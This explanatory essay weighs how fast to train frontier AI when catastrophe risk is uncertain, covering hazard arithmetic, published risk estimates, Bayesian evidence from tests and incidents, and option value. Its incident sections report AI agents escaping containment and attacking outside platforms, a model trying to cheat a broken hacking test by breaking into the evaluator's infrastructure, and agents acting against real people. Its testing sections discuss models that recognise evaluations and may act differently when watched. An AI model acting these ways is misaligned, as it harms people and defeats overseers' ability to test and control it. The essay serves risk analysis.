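# How fast to train frontier AI when the risk of catastrophe is uncertain

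## What is being decided, and what is unknown?

Frontier training means training AI models more capable than any that exist. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do it, using large amounts of *compute* (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them). More capable models have generally been more useful, but many researchers, including some who build the models, think a capable enough model could cause a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible outcome such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over AI. Nobody knows how likely that is, but companies and governments still have to decide how fast to train.

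Companies and governments decide repeatedly how fast to train frontier AI. At any time, a company can train a larger model as fast as its compute allows, let capability grow more slowly (*pacing*), stop training more capable models for a set time or until some condition is met (a *pause*), or resume after a pause. A government can try to require any of these. Both will face the same options a few months later with more evidence, so either can also commit in advance to a rule for how the speed will change with the evidence (an *adaptive policy*).

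Some of the possible results are irreversible, which sets this problem apart from most repeated choices. A company that pauses and turns out to have been too cautious can start again, having lost some revenue and perhaps some of its lead, but nobody can try again after a permanent loss of control. Engineers usually make a technology safer by studying its failures. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) points out that this method is useless where a single failure is final, so any assessment of the risk has to be made in advance. The project also concedes that the point of no return is hard to identify. A chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's own data centre may already be past it. Anyone who waited for a billion deaths before declaring an AI takeover might do so long after governments had lost the power to intervene.

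Training a model, using it inside the company and releasing it to the public are separate decisions, and each can be dangerous. A company's engineers may have a new model write code or run experiments for its successor well before any customer can use it. The Indian Express reported that in 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke out of containment, reached the internet and attacked outside platforms. This became known as the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. A limit on public release alone would not have applied to those agents. Yet governments can most easily regulate release and access. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that had already been released. The order did not restrict training. The AI Futures Project proposes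 that a pause cover internal models too. It also proposes a rule for internal use alone, under which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least some set time earlier, such as nine months.

### How danger adds up

Whether going slower is safer depends on how danger accumulates. Economists who study environmental catastrophes have a vocabulary for this, and Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies it to AI. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Add the hazard rate up over a period and the result is the *cumulative hazard*, H. The probability of catastrophe within the period is then

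P = 1 − e^(−H).

A hazard of 1 percent a month, held for a year, gives a cumulative hazard of 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard counts only if the earlier months passed safely. This gap hardly matters when the cumulative hazard is small, but it does when the hazard is large. A cumulative hazard of 1 gives a probability of 63 percent, and a probability of 75 percent needs a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. The AI Futures Project offers 1 percent a month as an example of a legal cap on the existential risk from each company. If three companies ran at that cap for a year, their hazards would sum to 0.36, which gives a probability of about 30 percent.

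Hazard comes in two forms. *State hazard* is the danger of having a model of a given capability in existence or use, and it grows with the time spent at that level. *Step hazard* is the danger of moving to a more capable model, whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how much capability increases. According to the EA Forum's entry on the distinction, Nick Bostrom appears to have originated it in *Superintelligence* (2014). The entry gives asteroids as an example of state risk, since a collision becomes more likely the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect them.

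Gan writes the total, for a developer who never pauses and learns nothing about safety on the way, as

H = ∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF.

Here F is capability, h(F) is the state hazard per month at that capability, t′(F) is the number of months spent per unit of capability gained, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit gained. Halving the speed doubles t′ and therefore the first integral. The second integral does not depend on speed, so slowing down increases the total state hazard but leaves the total step hazard unchanged.

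As an invented example, suppose a planned gain in capability takes a year at full speed, with a state hazard of 0.005 a month and a step hazard of 0.06 for the whole gain. The total is 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12, the 11 percent of the earlier example. Spreading the same gain over two years raises the total to 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.18, or about 16 percent, so the slower path is more dangerous. Now suppose the developer first spends a year on safety research that halves every later hazard. The wait adds 0.06 in state hazard, but development then adds 0.06 instead of 0.12, so the total is again 0.12. Waiting therefore lowers the total risk only if the research more than halves the later hazards. If it reduces them by less, the developer would have been safer starting development at once.

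A rushed step is probably more dangerous than a careful one, but only because people use the extra time for testing, repair and preparation. A delay that nobody uses has drawbacks and no benefits. Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute took a similar view. Optimists and pessimists alike thought that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

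### The missing quantities

To apply this arithmetic to real models, a decision-maker would need to know how large the hazard is today and how steeply it rises with capability. Nobody knows either. In Gan's numerical scenario, which covers 18 months of full-speed progress, the hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Gan assumed the shape of that curve. If the curve were flatter, the early months would deserve a far larger share of the caution.

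The result of the waiting year in the example depended on *safety productivity*, which is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard of later models. Gan calls it the central unknown and says that nobody has measured it in units of hazard. In the scenario, a month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. This figure was calculated backwards from the AI Futures Project's guess about how much good a regime of capped risk would do.

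Slowing training would also delay or prevent some of AI's benefits, including services, discoveries and economic growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) frames the tradeoff as the highest probability of extinction that a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. Any answer requires an estimate of how much faster growth would be, which is also a forecast about AI systems that have not been built.

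### The published estimates

Four sets of published estimates of the total risk come up often. The highest come from the AI Futures Project. Another set comes from Samotsvety (2022), a small group of forecasters, most of them recruited for their track records. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave figures twice as a private individual. He first gave them in September, in a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), and again in a November podcast interview covered by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The table also includes the Forecasting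 Research Institute's panel, whose members gave answers for two speeds of progress.

| Source | Event | Period and condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Irreversible AI takeover | 18 months at full speed, starting when AI fully automates coding | 75% |
| Samotsvety, September 2022 | Takeover by AI with goals its makers did not intend | By 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% (individuals: 3% to 91.5%) |
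| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI advances | No date; or within 100 years | Median 5% either way |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | No date | Median 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI-caused deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100, if progress to 2030 is slow; if rapid | Median expert 2%; 10% |
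| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026, in Constantin | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |

The AI Futures Project offers the 75 percent figure "for the sake of example", as what a set of imagined risk assessors might conclude, and says in the same passage that it is highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of making AI safe. The figure applies only if a milestone is reached, which the median forecasts of the project's members place between 2027 and 2030, and if nobody slows down afterwards. With a cap on risk in force, the imagined assessors put the figure at 40 percent.

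The period a risk estimate covers matters as much as the event it describes. If the risk is spread evenly, 75 percent over 18 months is a hazard of nearly 8 percent a month, while Samotsvety's 25 percent by 2100 is about 0.03 percent a month. The two percentages differ by a factor of three, but the average monthly rates differ by a factor of about 250. Most of that gap comes from assuming an even spread, and no forecaster thinks the danger is spread evenly over the century. Still, the gap shows that comparing the two percentages directly tells us little.

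The researchers' median probability was higher for AI causing extinction or disempowerment through loss of control than for AI causing it in any way. The first cannot be more likely, because it is included in the second. Separate groups answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the wording seems to have affected the answers about as much as the content did. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite an experiment in which college graduates' answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was put. They also note that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting. Only 15 percent of those they contacted took part. The means, from 14 to 19 percent, are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers.

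Estimates also depend on who is asked. The five Samotsvety members who had not been deeply involved in effective altruism, a movement much concerned with AI risk, before they joined gave an estimate of 14 percent rather than 25. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of concerned experts put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while a group of sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records, put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group changed its estimate much after long discussion. Field, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts know little about the core ideas of AI safety, and that this lack of exposure accounts for part of the disagreement. That may be right, but people who are already worried are also the most likely to read about the subject.

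Christiano's estimates are the most recent and cover the shortest periods. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he meant AI systems that pursue their own goals and that people could no more stop than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thought takeover would be something like a coin flip if AI were developed by the fastest and easiest route. He added that there is no quantitative model or reference class to consult, and that any number is somebody's subjective opinion. His estimate of the risk within one year more than doubled in about ten weeks, partly because AI systems had produced several hundred mathematical results in roughly a month. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us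 all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent.

Estimates of risk help in choosing a speed only if they show how the risk changes with speed, and few do. The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates of 2 and 10 percent come closest, but their two scenarios differ in how capable AI has become by 2030 as well as in how fast it got there. The estimates therefore don't show how the risk would change if the same capability arrived later.

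### From open letters to company policy

Public demands for a halt came well before any of this was company policy. In early 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender replied that the letter focused on hypothetical threats and neglected the harm AI was already doing. The letter had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. In October 2025 the same institute gathered more than 1,000 signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outthink people at nearly every cognitive task. The signatories wanted the ban to last until there was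 broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for it, but they did not say how to establish either.

In 2026 the heads of the companies took up the question themselves. AI models had begun to do a growing share of the work of building their successors, agents had escaped a test in the Hugging Face incident, and in July more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies had asked for the means to pace development. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing down, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed in public. OpenAI had already paused training on one model for a little over two weeks. Amodei had not signed the 2023 letter. He wrote that the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the danger from them, and that slowing down to study them would have been like researching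 human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He was now betting on safety productivity, because he thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

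## What can evidence say about the size of the risk, and how quickly?

Amodei's objection to the 2023 letter was that studying the models of the time would have taught too little. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability after an observation, gives a way to calculate how much an observation teaches. Take two hypotheses, that a system is dangerous and that it is safe, and write the belief as odds, so that a probability of 50 percent becomes odds of 1 to 1 and a probability of 20 percent becomes odds of 1 to 4. Then

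odds after = odds before × P(observation if dangerous) / P(observation if safe).

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. If it equals 1, the observation should not change anyone's estimate of the risk, however dramatic it was. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more the estimate should change. The main evidence about AI catastrophe is the absence of one so far, the results of safety tests, and smaller-scale incidents.

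### The absence of catastrophe

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is either 0.1 percent or 2 percent a month, and that both rates initially seem equally likely. The probability of a year without catastrophe is 0.999^12, or 98.8 percent, at the lower rate and 0.98^12, or 78.5 percent, at the higher rate. The likelihood ratio is 0.785/0.988, about 0.79, so one safe year reduces the probability of the higher rate only from 50 to 44 percent. This is weak evidence against the higher rate because most years would be safe even at 2 percent a month.

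Starting from even odds, it takes about 153 months without a catastrophe, nearly 13 years, to bring the probability of the high-hazard hypothesis down to 5 percent. If the hazard really were 2 percent a month, the chance of a catastrophe within that time would be about 95 percent. The two figures match because moving from even odds to 1 to 19 requires survival to be 1/19 as likely under the high hazard as under the low one. Survival under the low hazard can't have a probability above 1, so its probability under the high hazard must be at most 1/19. Anyone who relies on survival alone for that much reassurance therefore accepts at least a 94.7 percent chance of catastrophe along the way if the hazard is high. A larger hazard would shorten the wait without reducing this risk. If the high hazard were 20 percent a month, the wait would be about 13 months, again with about a 95 percent chance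 of catastrophe.

When n trials have produced no failures, statisticians use the *rule of three*, which puts the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of failure per trial at about 3/n. The bound is the failure rate p at which n safe trials in a row would have only a 5 percent chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p. No AI catastrophe occurred in the 48 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Counting each month as a trial, the bound is 3/48, or about 6 percent a month. At that rate, a catastrophe within a year is slightly more likely than not. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent a month would take 3,000 safe months, or 250 years.

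Even the 6 percent bound is too reassuring as a guide to the future, because the rule applies only if all the trials are alike. Suppose that under one hypothesis the hazard stays at 0.1 percent a month permanently, while under another it is 0.1 percent until AI can automate its own development and 20 percent afterwards. Both hypotheses give the same probability to every safe month before that point, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and we cannot distinguish them by observing more safe months with weaker models. Those months are evidence against the view that weaker models would cause a catastrophe, but most people worried about AI did not hold that view. In Gan's scenario, for example, most of the danger comes at the end. Learning can be slow in other fields too. Several decades of research hardly narrowed estimates of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles.

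### Do survivors underestimate past risk?

Nobody can look back on the extinction of humanity. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people therefore underestimate the kinds of disaster that would have prevented them from existing. Let P be the chance that a disaster strikes in some long era, and Q the chance that such a disaster kills everyone. Among the worlds that still have inhabitants, the share with a disaster in their records is

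P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ).

With P at 50 percent and Q at 90 percent, this comes to 0.05/0.55, or 9 percent. Survivors who estimated the chance of disaster from how often it occurred in their own history would get 9 percent when it was really 50. As Q approaches 100 percent, the frequency they see falls toward zero, whatever the value of P. By this reasoning, the twelve safe months in the example above would be no evidence about the hazard, and the probability that it is high would stay at 50 percent.

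Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), denies that there is a bias to correct. The dispute is about whether people should count their own survival as evidence or take it for granted. The probability that a world survives and has no catastrophe in its record is 1 − P, whatever Q is, so someone who counts both facts has ordinary evidence for a low P. Taking survival for granted means dividing by its probability, 1 − PQ, which removes almost all of that evidence when Q is close to 1. Philosophers often compare this to a prisoner who faces fifty marksmen and finds that they have all missed. The prisoner could not have observed the other outcome, but still has an excellent reason to suspect that they meant to miss.

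Thomas's side of the argument looks stronger for AI than for prehistoric asteroids. Someone alive in 2022 could have written down the two hypotheses, their odds, and the chance of reaching 2026 under each, and has no obvious reason to discard the calculation on reaching 2026. Nobody was around to set odds before the asteroids, so the answer there depends on contested theories of what people can infer from their own existence. The dispute also makes little numerical difference when the record is short. The two sides' answers are 44 and 50 percent after twelve months, but 5 and 50 percent after 153 months.

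### Safety tests

A good test provides much more evidence than a year without a catastrophe, and provides it much faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous system fails a test 80 percent of the time and a safe one fails it 10 percent of the time. Starting from even odds, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9 and lowers the probability that the system is dangerous to 18 percent, while a failure raises it to 89 percent. Two passes, if the results are independent, lower it to just under 5 percent, a level that took 153 months to reach from survival alone. Nick Bostrom has included repeated safety tests of this sort in a model of when to pause.

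All of this assumes that the system behaves the same way in the test as it would elsewhere. If a dangerous system recognises the test and behaves well enough to fail only 15 percent of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.9 and leaves the probability of danger at 49 percent. It would then take 52 independent passes to bring that probability down to 5 percent.

In practice the testers don't know which of these situations they are in. Suppose they think there is a 50 percent chance that a dangerous system would recognise the test. Ten passes in a row would then leave the probability of danger at 22 percent. If they were sure that no system could recognise the test, the same ten passes would bring that probability below one in a million. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether a dangerous system would recognise the test, and repeating the test does little to resolve it.

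Models now often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic's own assessment used a narrower measure. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states went through transcripts, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It had in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic did little to estimate how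 the awareness changed behaviour, or even in which direction.

The objection is a good one, because applying Bayes' rule requires knowing how often a dangerous model fails a test once it suspects it is being tested, and that figure is missing. If a model suspected a test in 96 percent of cases but behaved the same regardless, the test would be as informative as before. Measuring the missing figure directly would take a model already known to be dangerous. Researchers can deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether the test catches it, but a model that became dangerous by accident might react differently.

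Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the same models' behavior in roughly similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models that correctly guessed the test's purpose respected the warnings 61 percent of the time, but those that thought it was checking whether they would resist malicious instructions hidden in the material did so only 23 percent of the time. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

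A test is also weaker evidence when safe systems fail it by mistake. Suppose safe systems in the invented example fail 40 percent of the time because they misread the test, while dangerous ones still fail 80 percent of the time. If a system was equally likely to be safe or dangerous before the test, a failure raises the probability that it is dangerous to 67 percent instead of 89, and a pass lowers it to 25 percent instead of 18.

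Watching models in real use avoids part of the problem. In Hsu and Arnesen's data, the models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 percent of test cases but only 5 to 24 percent of real ones. Developers often have a second AI model watch an agent's actions and read its reasoning. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical study behind AISI's warning, found that many of the properties that let such monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

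### Measuring capability

Since the hazard probably rises with capability, decision-makers also need to know how capable the latest models are. METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. METR gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people need. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

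The measurements are also getting harder to make. Tasks that challenge the newest models take people days, and METR has few of them. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that by April the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. With a doubling every 3.6 months, the two ends of that range are more than a year of progress apart.

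Researchers know how fast AI time horizons are growing better than they know how long the horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

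It is also hard to tell how much more dangerous a longer horizon makes a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents succeeded at 46 percent of the company's own research tasks of two to four hours, twice the rate in March. That suggests a horizon of a few hours in the company's daily work, far below the 27 hours on METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes this gap as a reason to distrust forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Models also did poorly on open-ended work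 at METR. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the critic Gary Marcus adds that success half the time is a low bar. He has in mind people who want to rely on AI for their work, and for them the criticism is fair. It is weaker when the worry is harm, because an agent with an even chance of breaking into a system on each independent try will fail ten times in a row only about once in a thousand.

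### Incidents and near misses

An incident is stronger evidence of danger the more surprising it would have been if the systems were safe. Suppose the chance of an agent escaping from a test in a given year is 60 percent if developers are bad at controlling their models and 30 percent if they are good at it. An escape then has a likelihood ratio of 2. It would raise a 50 percent estimate that developers are bad at control to 67 percent, a 10 percent estimate to 18 percent, and a 90 percent estimate to 95 percent. People who agree on how strong the evidence is can therefore still disagree about whether developers are bad at control.

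Likelihood ratios also show how much evidence a published change of mind implies. If Christiano's later estimate for takeover within a year was 10 percent, the move from 4 percent implies a modest likelihood ratio of about 2.7 for everything he learned in between. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned experts' estimate was 20 percent and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Moving the sceptics to the concerned experts' estimate would take a combined likelihood ratio of about 200, or nearly eight independent incidents that each double the odds.

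Real incidents are rarely independent, and people seldom agree on their likelihood ratios. AISI has had two of its own. In one, staff had accidentally misconfigured a test of hacking ability so that no model could solve it. The model being tested tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI says no damage followed. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the other, more serious incident, in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during a test, well outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. By October it could resume most of its evaluation work.

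A worried reader will notice how hard the first model tried to cheat, while a less worried one will notice that the alert worked and that the test was broken. The attempt is evidence about what models will do when a task is impossible, and the alert is evidence about whether people can stop them. The second incident is evidence of unsafe behaviour, and also of how much freedom AISI had given the agents. Once AISI has tightened its controls, a year with few incidents will be weaker evidence about the models than it would have been before. The number of incidents also depends on how many agents are running and how closely people are watching them, so a rising count need not mean that each agent has become more dangerous.

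Expert investigation doesn't always settle such questions. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had deep access to the company but found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Neither METR nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outside readers could not judge its weight.

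METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. Many readers shifted sharply towards expecting faster progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi made only a minor revision, having already expected something similar. Under Bayes' rule that response is reasonable, but so is "nothing new here" from someone who would have said it about any result. One way to tell the two apart is to have people write down beforehand how likely they think each result is under each hypothesis.

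### Putting frequencies on imagined events

Small incidents may not resemble the catastrophe that people fear, and a record of small incidents encourages the assumption that the worst event so far is about the worst possible. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose to fill the gap with imagined events. They borrow a model from insurance, the compound Poisson process, in which total losses up to time t are

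X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

N(t) is the number of damaging events by time t, and each Z is the loss from one event. The events arrive at random at an average rate λ, so expected losses by time t are λt times the average loss per event. If some kind of AI disaster happened once every 50 years on average and cost 500 billion dollars each time, expected losses would be 10 billion dollars a year. Carpenter and colleagues' fuller version adds a steady trend and everyday random variation to these sudden losses.

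The numbers would come from a repeated exercise in which an agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe and insurance underwriters estimate its probability and cost. The underwriters revise their estimates as real events occur. The agency combines the results, publishes them with the story, and starts on another story. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible events into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those known to God alone, and each round is meant to move events out of the last group. In one of their sample stories, a terrorist uses an AI model to make a nerve agent and spreads it in the New York subway.

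Carpenter and colleagues cite as precedent a US terrorism insurance programme that asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. Nothing like it had ever happened, but insurers could base their estimates on the buildings and workers in the area. They were not asked how often to expect such an attack. For AI, frequency is harder to estimate than losses, and underwriters have no special knowledge of it. Detailed scenarios may even mislead them, because each added detail makes a scenario less probable but often makes it seem more believable. Carpenter and colleagues instead expect detail to restrain pessimism, because it lets underwriters see which steps would have to occur for an implausible scenario to happen.

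The framework works best for serious but survivable harms, such as attacks on power grids, because underwriters could start to correct their guesses after a few years of real losses. An irreversible catastrophe happens at most once. The sum then has a single term, the size of the loss no longer helps distinguish between forecasts, and the model reduces to the earlier formula for the probability of catastrophe, with a cumulative hazard of λt. The forecast then depends entirely on λ, and there would be no later losses to use to correct it.

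## When is it worth holding back in order to learn?

If we can't use later losses to correct a forecast of catastrophe, we have to gather evidence before taking the dangerous step, which usually takes time. Environmental economists have long asked when such a delay is worthwhile. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered development that would permanently destroy a natural area whose value nobody yet knows. An owner who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, when people may know more about its value. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation undervalues preservation because it compares developing now with never developing, and leaves out the option of preserving the land, learning its value and then choosing.

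Claude Henry made a similar argument in the same year, and economists use the term *irreversibility effect* for the resulting tendency to hold back. Fisher (1997) admits in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that generations of cost-benefit analysts, Fisher among them, had replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer can scale up an AI system that has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Scaling gains 100 if the system is safe and loses 600 if it is dangerous, while leaving the system alone gains and loses nothing. These numbers are invented, and a loss of 600 is far too small to stand for human extinction, but they make the steps easy to check. Scaling now is worth

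0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30.

A developer who had to scale now or never would therefore scale.

Now let the developer wait for one period, which shrinks every payoff by 10 percent. If the developer learns nothing in the meantime, waiting is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, and scaling now is better. But suppose that during the wait somebody produces a test that catches half of all dangerous systems and never fails a safe one. The developer scales if the system passes and gives up if it fails. The chance of scaling a dangerous system falls from 10 percent to 5, and waiting is worth

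0.9 × (0.9 × 100 − 0.05 × 600) = 54.

A test that caught every dangerous system would make waiting worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. The table shows how these values change when delay causes a greater loss. Scaling now is worth 30 in every case.

| Delay shrinks payoffs by | Waiting, no learning | Waiting, test catches half | Waiting, test catches all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 54 | 81 |
| 30% | 21 | 42 | 63 |
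| 50% | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| 70% | 9 | 18 | 27 |

With the half-effective test, waiting breaks even when delay halves the payoff. If delay reduces the payoff by 70 percent, even a perfect test does not justify waiting. If delay reduces the payoff by only 10 percent, a test that caught 6 percent of dangerous systems would be good enough.

Much of this depends on the loss being irreversible. If the developer could switch off a dangerous system after it had done damage of 100, scaling now would be worth 80 and waiting for the half-effective test only 76.5, so it would be better to scale the system and find out whether it was dangerous.

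The answer also depends on how likely danger seemed at the start. With the half-effective test and a 10 percent cost of delay, the developer should scale at once if the probability of danger is below about 3 percent. Above 25 percent the developer should give up, because even a system that passed would be too risky. Between those figures the developer should wait for the test, so two people who put the danger at 4 and 13 percent can agree to wait without settling their disagreement. A developer who ignored the possibility of learning would scale at any probability up to 14 percent. *The precautionary principle when project implementation capacity is congestible* (Heyes and Kapur, 2023) derives a similar range for land development, in which a planner would build if forced to decide today but waits if the decision can be postponed. With a larger loss, waiting is best at lower probabilities,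 between about 0.03 and 0.3 percent if the loss is 60,000.

### Risk aversion and real options

None of these calculations depends on the developer disliking risk. A risk-averse developer might treat the loss of 600 as if it were 900, which would reduce the value of scaling now to zero and give the developer a reason to hold back whether or not a test was coming. In the example, waiting has extra value only because the developer expects to learn something. Arrow and Fisher called this extra value *quasi-option value* because economists had already used "option value" for a quantity that depends on risk aversion and can be negative.

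Quasi-option value is the amount that learning adds to a decision the developer has already postponed. If X is the payoff from scaling after the wait, and the developer can always choose zero instead, it is

E[max(0, E[X | test result])] − max(0, E[X]).

The first term is the expected payoff if the developer chooses after seeing the result, and the second is the expected payoff if the developer chooses using only the average. For the half-effective test, the difference is 54 − 27 = 27. The difference can never be negative, because a developer can always ignore a result.

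Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached a related idea through finance. A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. In *real options* theory, a firm that could build a factory but has not yet done so holds a similar right, which it loses by building. Dixit and Pindyck, quoted in the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options*, say the theory covers investments that are at least partly irreversible, with uncertain rewards and flexible timing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari 2026) applies the theory to firms that buy AI, which may do better to wait if a system they install now would soon be out of date.

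Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the best result available to someone who can act now or later, minus the best available to someone who must act now or never. In the example, that is 54 − 30 = 24. Fisher argued in 1997 that this was the same quantity as quasi-option value, but *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows that they can differ. Here they differ by 3, the amount a developer would lose by delaying without learning anything.

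Confusing the two can lead to a bad decision, because a positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting. Under Traeger's rule, the developer adds the quasi-option value to the value of being able to scale later without learning anything, and waits only if the sum exceeds the value of scaling now. If the test caught only 5 percent of dangerous systems, the quasi-option value would be 2.7 and the value of being able to scale later without learning would be 27. Waiting would then be worth 29.7, slightly less than scaling now, so the developer would not wait, and Dixit and Pindyck's option value would be zero.

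Economists have seldom measured quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which this value affected the decision much less than ordinary valuation questions did, such as what the forests are worth to other countries. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75 percent of what people would pay for the clean-up. Nobody has a comparable measurement for frontier training, so the example shows only how the value arises, not how large it is for AI.

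### What has to be true for waiting to pay

The OECD points out that there is nothing to gain by waiting if it can't reduce the uncertainty. This was in effect Amodei's objection to the 2023 letter. The chance of learning need not be high if little is lost by waiting. In the example, waiting for the half-effective test is worthwhile if there is more than a one in nine chance that it will be ready in time. If the loss from waiting is 30 percent, the chance has to exceed 43 percent.

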